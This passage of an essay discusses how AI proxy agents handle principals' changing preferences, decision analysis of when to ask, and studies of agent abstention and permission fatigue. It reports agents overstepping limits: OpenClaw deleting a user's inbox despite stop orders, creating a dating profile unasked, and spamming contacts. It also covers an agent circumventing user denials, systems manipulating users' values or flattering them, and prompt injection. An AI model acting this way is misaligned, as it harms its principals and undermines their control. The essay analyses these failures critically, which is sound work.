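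Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and average how much the past, present and future selves value each outcome, giving some more weight than others. He recalls in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he developed it in a book he wrote after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

Suppose the person's present self rates adopting at 40 out of 100 and staying child-free at 70. As a parent they would rate adopting at 90, and without a child they would still rate staying child-free at 70. If the future self has weight *w* and the present self has weight 1 − *w*, adopting scores 40 + 50*w*, which exceeds 70 when *w* is above 0.6. Pettigrew's paper leaves open what the weights should be and whether past selves should have any.

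Whoever sets *w* therefore makes the decision, just as whoever set α decided Maria's vote on healthcare. Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own choices. A proxy could use it to ask the principal a question, such as how they expect to feel in ten years, but if the proxy set the weights itself, it would be deciding whether the principal became a parent.

### A value model made from old records

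A proxy trained on twenty years of messages has learned mostly what its principal was like in the past. If the training data stops when the traveller is 40, it can't show that she changed her mind at 42. Adding a memory may not solve this. *HabitusMem* notes that agents often act on outdated preferences because their stored records don't indicate which preferences still hold.

One way to detect a change is to look for repetition. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares the average of a person's recent behaviour with a long-run average that moves slowly. Suppose the traveller has always taken trains, and the proxy records each train as 1 and each flight as 0. The recent average covers three trips, and the long-run average keeps 90% of its old value after each trip. After one flight the averages are 0.67 and 0.90, a gap of 0.23. After two they are 0.33 and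 0.81, a gap of 0.48. If the proxy looks for a gap above 0.4, it will detect a change after the second flight. (The published method also rescales the gap.)

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a test for personal agents, built on a similar principle from more than a million social media events. It treats isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as possible changes in what a user wants. An explicit action, such as a "like", counts as one point and an implicit one, such as lingering on a post, as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, perhaps in a place the user is about to visit, needs only three.

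This is sensible for social media, where someone who scrolls past a video may dislike it or may just be busy, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to obey an order. The first order after a change of mind always looks like an isolated contradiction, so a proxy that waited for more evidence would overrule the traveller just when its records were out of date. The proxy should book the flight she ordered and use the averages to decide what to suggest next time.

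If an instruction looks like a slip, the proxy should check with its principal before acting. She might have asked for a flight in a message that also mentions parking at the station, or entered a date that has already passed. She will usually correct a slip when the proxy shows her the details.

Temptation takes longer to recognise. In Pettigrew's example, he wants to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once he has logged on, and after logging off wishes he had kept to five. If the traveller had often ordered flights late at night and regretted them by morning, her records would show the same pattern. A real change of mind is more likely to last and to show up elsewhere. She might also stop donating to a climate charity, for example, and tell a friend why.

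The traveller's circumstances could also have changed while her values stayed the same. Pettigrew suggests that someone who prefers a rollercoaster at 20 and a vintage steam train at 90 may have wanted physical pleasure both times. Likewise, the traveller may still care about the climate but have a back injury that makes long train journeys painful. She would then want the old rule back when she recovers.

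The proxy can rarely tell these explanations apart from purchases alone. *TransMem* (2026) proposes a memory that records changes in preference, including the old preference, the new one, and when and why it changed. The traveller is the best source for the reason. If nothing suggests a slip, the proxy can book the flight and then ask whether to drop the train rule or treat this trip as an exception.

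Without her answer, the proxy could reinforce its own mistake. If it stops showing her trains after she books a few flights, she will book more flights partly because she sees no other options. Her records will then seem to confirm that she prefers flying.

### When the proxy changes the principal

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. If she is competent, her new instruction should normally prevail, like the general's second order. But suppose the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant would then be partly responsible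 for her change of mind.

The usual mathematical model of an AI agent has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and one reward function that scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same person may therefore score the same event differently at different times, and the agent has no single best course of action until a designer decides which scores count.

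In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Normally, Bob scores seeing the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to normal. The table shows the totals over three steps when Bob starts out normal.

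| Whose values score the three steps | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |

If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that moment, it accepts −100 at the first step to gain 100 at each of the next two. With two steps, it would leave him alone, because converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20. If it scores every step by his final values, his original objection no longer counts, and converting him scores higher than leaving him alone even when there is only one step.

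Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these two objectives. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time learn from people's reactions at each moment. Chatbots trained on human ratings learn from judgements people make after reading the answer, which can reward a model for flattering them or hiding information.

Serving the values Bob had at the start protects him here, but only because he started out normal. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his values, it would keep him one, and draw him back in if he began to have doubts. A system that serves someone's initial values may not even preserve them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it, and then keeps encouraging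 him.

### Why caution isn't enough

Carroll and colleagues consider five more objectives. A designer could declare one set of values correct, but would have to justify the choice, and serving those values might still change them, as it changed Derek's. The system could look only one step ahead, but then it might show people clickbait, which gets attention at first but reduces trust later. It could use the values that a person would have developed without it. That lets people change, but doesn't let the system help them change for the better, and the system would still push Derek into poetry.

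The other two objectives are more cautious. One requires the person's values to develop as they would have without the system, which in most of the examples prevents the system from acting at all. The other allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person might come to hold. This protects every possible version of Bob, but in his case it rules out any action.

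Inaction is less attractive in the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she approves of it, even for the next time she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her exactly the same numbers as Bob, so no formula that uses only those numbers can recommend nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. Anyone who thinks the system should treat them differently must be relying on something else.

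These invented examples assume that the system knows every reward function a person might have. Real systems know much less, but better knowledge wouldn't remove the conflict, because tired Diana and energetic Diana would still disagree. She could settle much of it by telling the trainer, when she is energetic, whether to nudge her when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences about how one's own preferences change.

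### Wanting to want something

An example from debates about corrigible AI shows why a proxy should be careful with a principal's preferences about his own future desires. On Monday, Max wants to wake up on Tuesday wanting to exercise. But he is wary of changing himself and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. A system that acts on its model of what he wants might find a way to give him that desire anyway, particularly if it considers his distrust unfounded. One that follows his instructions would leave his desires alone, because he hasn't told it to change them.

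A defender of value models could reply that Max also wants to be cautious, so an accurate model would include that. But the system would then have to weigh his caution against his wish to exercise, which Max hasn't done himself. If it got the balance wrong, Max might never object, because the mistake would have changed what he wanted.

His approval on Tuesday would therefore be weak evidence that the system had acted well. Pettigrew, drawing on work by Paul and Cass Sunstein, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. The new parent loves the child and is sincerely glad about the interference, but the government has still violated the parent's autonomy.

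Max could instead tell his proxy to put a run in his calendar at seven and remind him twice. This might also change what he wants, but he has chosen the method, he can see it working and he can cancel it.

A ban on all influence would go too far. If a proxy had to keep Max's values as close as possible to what they would have been without it, it would have a reason to avoid discussing the history of philosophy with him. It also couldn't protect him from other people's manipulation, because without the proxy that manipulation would have changed his values. A better rule would forbid hidden or deceptive influence and let Max decide how much open persuasion he wants.

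### Evidence from people who use AI

The 2025 experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that AI models can reinforce people's attitudes, and the 2026 experiment on AI safety budgets suggests that people's views can also shift after an agent speaks for them. Neither shows whether a system has more influence when it knows its user well, or what happens after years of use. Jiang and colleagues tested how models behave when they have information about a user, but not how users' opinions change. They looked for over-personalisation, which includes flattery and bringing up a known interest too often. Adding a memory had different, sometimes opposite, effects on different models.

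A more informative experiment would randomly assign people a proxy with a memory, a proxy without one, or no proxy, and repeatedly ask them the same questions about their values over a year. The group without a proxy would show how much people's values change anyway. If the people whose proxies had memories became more fixed in their views than the others, or moved closer to the model's positions, personalisation would be the likely cause.

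A proxy can also keep a dated record of what it told its principal before she changed her mind. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her ten times over six weeks not to worry about her health, and she then asks for fast food. The assistant should show her those messages along with her original rule, and order the food if she still wants it.

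## Personal agents that overstepped, and when a proxy should ask

Early in 2026, several people reported that their personal agents had done things they never asked for. Three of the best-documented cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to its user's email, messaging apps and other accounts. An OpenClaw agent can act without being prompted. By default, it reads a checklist every 30 minutes and decides whether anything needs action, according to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*.

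### A true wish taken as permission

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to see what his OpenClaw agent could do, so he told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent also made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. "Yes, I am looking for love," Luo told the news agency AFP in February, in a report The Star published as *Hot bots*. But he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

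AFP's report doesn't make clear whether the agent inferred that Luo wanted a partner or joined MoltMatch only because he had said "other platforms". If it inferred his wish, it was right but still had no permission to act on it. If it was following the order, it read his words too broadly, since someone who mentions Moltbook and other platforms probably means sites where agents talk to one another, whereas a dating profile presents Luo himself to strangers. A human agent with the same order would have had good reason to ask, as agency law expects when an order is unclear and the principal can be reached.

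The profile also misrepresented Luo, with a promise that he would "take you on a midnight ride to watch the city lights". He could have corrected this in a minute if the agent had shown him a draft.

Asking the principal doesn't always protect other people, though. AFP found that one of the site's most popular profiles used photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. An academic told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account in her likeness. If so, asking that person for approval would not have protected Chong, because they had no right to use her photographs.

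### A standing order lost

Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting her email in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she was typing "STOP OPENCLAW". It continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

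The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation because the model is running out of room. She said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. She later called her reliance on the test a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

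The agent apologised too. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes it as writing, "I violated it. You're right to be upset," and promising that it wouldn't happen again. If that promise exists only in the conversation, the next compaction could remove it as well. It would be safer to keep standing instructions in a separate file that the software adds back after every compaction, or to have the email service refuse bulk deletions until Yue approves them.

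The agent didn't weigh Yue's order against anything, so her case is not an argument against obedience. A model of her values might have helped once the order was gone. Hardly anyone wants an agent to throw away most of their inbox unseen, so an agent with no order to delete emails should have asked first. Its failure to stop is more alarming, because by then she had told it plainly three times what she wanted.

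### Access without an order

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had his OpenClaw agent send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. "I realised it wasn't buggy. It was dangerous," he told Bloomberg, in a report The Star published as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). He has since written his own security patches for the program.

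OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was "simply not done yet" and was meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks. Boyd is a software engineer, so that defence is weak here.

Bloomberg's report doesn't mention Boyd asking the agent to message anyone, or wanting anything that the messages might have helped achieve. The most likely explanation is a malfunction, which a more accurate understanding of Boyd might not have prevented. A cap of ten messages an hour, enforced by separate software, would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

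### A double that helped the other side

Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist, spent a year travelling for work and built an AI double for her 15-year-old son. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* that Baldeo gave it screenshots of their text messages and documents about her values and the family's rules, and encouraged her son to ask it for advice. When he asked how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago, its answer began, "Your mom very much values new experiences."

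The advice worked, according to Tech Times UK's *Mom's AI Clone Was Used Against Her* (2026). Baldeo told Business Insider that her first reaction was "I was manipulated by my own reasoning." On reflection, she thought her son had found a clever use for the double.

The double could not give permission, and Baldeo heard the request and decided for herself, so the incident was less serious than the headline suggests. But if she had let the double approve outings while she was in the air, her son could have tried one argument after another until it approved the trip, and she would have found out afterwards. A more accurate double might be easier to exploit in this way, because it would predict better which arguments persuade her.

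In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in an email or web page, and the agent reads them as if they came from its principal. Kasimir Schulz, a security researcher, told Bloomberg that OpenClaw combines three risks: it has access to private data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads content that nobody has vetted. An agent with all three could obey an emailed command to send the principal's bank statements to a stranger.

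The text of Luo's profile is the only one of these failures that a better value model would clearly have fixed. Asking the principal could have prevented both the profile and the deletions, if the agent had recognised that it needed to ask and had waited for the answer.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a principal tells her proxy to cancel a hotel booking, and the proxy suspects she named the wrong hotel. Let *p* be the probability that the order is mistaken, *L* the loss from following a mistaken order, *M* the loss from overriding a sound one, and *c* the loss from asking. The expected loss is *pL* for following, (1 − *p*)*M* for overriding, and *c* for asking, so the proxy should choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

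Suppose *p* is 0.2. If the order is a mistake, rebooking the room will cost $100 more, so *L* is 100. If the order is sound and the proxy keeps the room anyway, she pays a $300 cancellation fee, so *M* is 300. Reading and answering a message takes $2 worth of her time. The table shows this case and three variations.

| Situation | Follow | Override | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can answer at once (*L* = 100, *c* = 2) | $20 | $240 | $2 |
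| Waiting for her answer incurs a $50 late fee (*L* = 100, *c* = 50) | $20 | $240 | $50 |
| The rooms are for her wedding and nobody could replace them (*L* = 10,000, *c* = 2) | $2,000 | $240 | $2 |
| The rooms are for her wedding and waiting incurs the late fee (*L* = 10,000, *c* = 50) | $2,000 | $240 | $50 |

In the first case, the proxy should ask if *p* is between 2% and 99.3%, follow the instruction if *p* is lower, and override it if *p* is higher. With the late fee, it should cancel the ordinary room as ordered. It should ask about the wedding rooms in either case.

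If she is unreachable until after the deadline, the proxy can only follow or override. Overriding is cheaper when *p* exceeds *M*/(*L* + *M*), which is 75% for the ordinary room but only 2.9% for the wedding rooms. A small doubt is therefore enough reason not to take an action that nobody can undo. Overriding here means leaving the booking alone, not booking a different hotel that the proxy thinks she would prefer.

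The same comparison works when the principal has given no instruction. For Luo, *p* would be the chance that he didn't want a dating profile, and *M* would be what he would lose if the agent didn't make one. That loss was tiny, because he could have joined the site the next day.

The calculations leave out two things. Someone whose proxy overrules her also loses her say in the decision, and that loss is hard to quantify. In addition, *p* comes from the proxy's own model, which may be wrong.

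Suppose the proxy has misunderstood her and puts *p* at 0.88, as the traveller's proxy did when it knew nothing about the sick relative. For the ordinary room, following her instruction then seems to cost $88 on average and overriding it $36. If asking costs $50, the proxy overrides her. But if the true chance of a mistake is 5%, following would cost $5 on average and overriding $285.

When asking costs $2, the same error does no harm, because asking is cheapest whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.05. The calculation is least trustworthy when the principal is hard to reach, which is when the proxy depends on it most. But a low enough estimate causes trouble even when she is at her desk. At a *p* of 0.01, following her instruction seems to cost only $1, less than asking, so the proxy doesn't ask.

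A proxy can look for signs of error that don't depend on its view of her tastes, such as an instruction to book a hotel in the wrong city. She can also set limits that apply whatever *p* is. The rule "Ask me before you delete anything or post in my name" would have covered both Luo's profile and Yue's email, as long as the software kept it.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Current agents are not good at recognising when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and should refuse or ask on the other, which contains a single problem, such as a missing detail or contradictory evidence. A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

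The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't have. Stronger models have come out since, but in this test, models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at judging when to stop. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

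The agents were also no more cautious when a task involved changing something. They declined or asked in about 63% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only required a report. They behaved as though *L* in the hotel example made no difference. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which could have left a real user without a flight. In tasks where a problem emerged partway through, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures.

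How often an agent asks the user questions depends heavily on its model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions. One running on DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, and one on Claude Haiku asked in up to 44.5%. The surrounding software also made a difference. A small OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own coding program as in another, perhaps because OpenAI's program gave it a tool for asking the user questions.

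Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask for clarification either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards instead. The first depends on whether the model asks when a request is ambiguous and answers when it is clear. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as judged by a separate copy of the model that doesn't change during training. Asking "Do you mean the Lisbon hotel or the Porto one?" could therefore earn much more of the second reward than asking "Could you tell me more?"

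Training of this general kind seems to work, at least on test questions. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear ones. But the test instructions came with labels marking them as vague or clear. Luo's phrase "other platforms" had no such label, and his agent apparently didn't recognize it as vague.

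### Too many questions

Asking also fails if the principal approves everything without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The software blog Hyrax describes a more telling test in which people reviewed commands that included dangerous ones. They caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

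These figures affect how useful it is to ask. If the principal's reply catches only a share *s* of her mistaken orders, asking costs *c* + (1 − *s*)*pL*. With the first set of hotel figures, that is 2 + 20(1 − *s*), which is less than the $20 cost of following only if *s* is above 10%. Asking is therefore slightly better than following at 17% and worse at 5%. A proxy's principal would probably catch more mistakes than this, because a disguised computer command is much harder to judge than the name of a hotel. But asking many trivial questions makes later questions less useful.

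Some people stop answering permission requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on a mode that approved everything. In 31, the permission request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Claude Code's auto mode uses such a reviewer, which caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the test that Hyrax describes. That result strongly supports automatic review of dangerous actions. It gives less support for letting a reviewer decide matters of taste, because a dating profile isn't dangerous in the way that deleting a disk is.

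Fatigue doesn't explain every careless-looking approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these extras. Those who had written standing rules, most of which required the agent to ask, saw fewer requests but allowed 67% of the extras they were asked about. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected already. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because the people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about.

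Some of those approvals may have been sensible. All 31 people with rules who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, which gave it permission, and many travellers would welcome the call. When asked whether it could read their private messages, 17 out of 23 agreed, but it is harder to believe that so many really wanted this.

A proxy that learns from such approvals may misread them. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to get work done rather than growing trust. If a value model counts each hurried click as a preference, *p* falls and the proxy asks the principal less often, even though she may only have been tired. Refusals can mislead it too. One person interviewed for that study had denied several requests, but the agent kept going by another route.

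Asking at better times would help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. In the experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), people finished sooner when they could confirm an agent's work partway through instead of only at the end. The extra check saved a lot of time when the agent had made an early mistake, but took slightly more time than it saved when the mistake came late. A proxy booking a trip to Lisbon might therefore show the traveller the dates, hotel and total price once, before it books anything, and not interrupt her while it fills in the forms.

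### How much say people want to keep

How much people want to delegate to an AI agent depends on the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 people from April to July 2026, each of whom considered nine tasks that an agent could do completely. They wanted the agent to do the entire task in 15% of their answers and none of it in 16%. They wanted it to do the entire task in 25% of answers about communication and 21% about travel, but 10% about mental health and emotional support.

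Asked how the agent should work, one respondent wrote "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another would let it find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for this kind of control. The others may want it too, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may have taken their final say for granted. All the respondents had used AI before, and most viewed it favourably, so the general public might want more control than they did.

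People don't always have to approve an agent's actions in advance to stay in control. One respondent wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof. That is reasonable when the person can sign up again the next day. Proof afterward would not have helped Yue, who needed the agent to ask before it deleted the first email.
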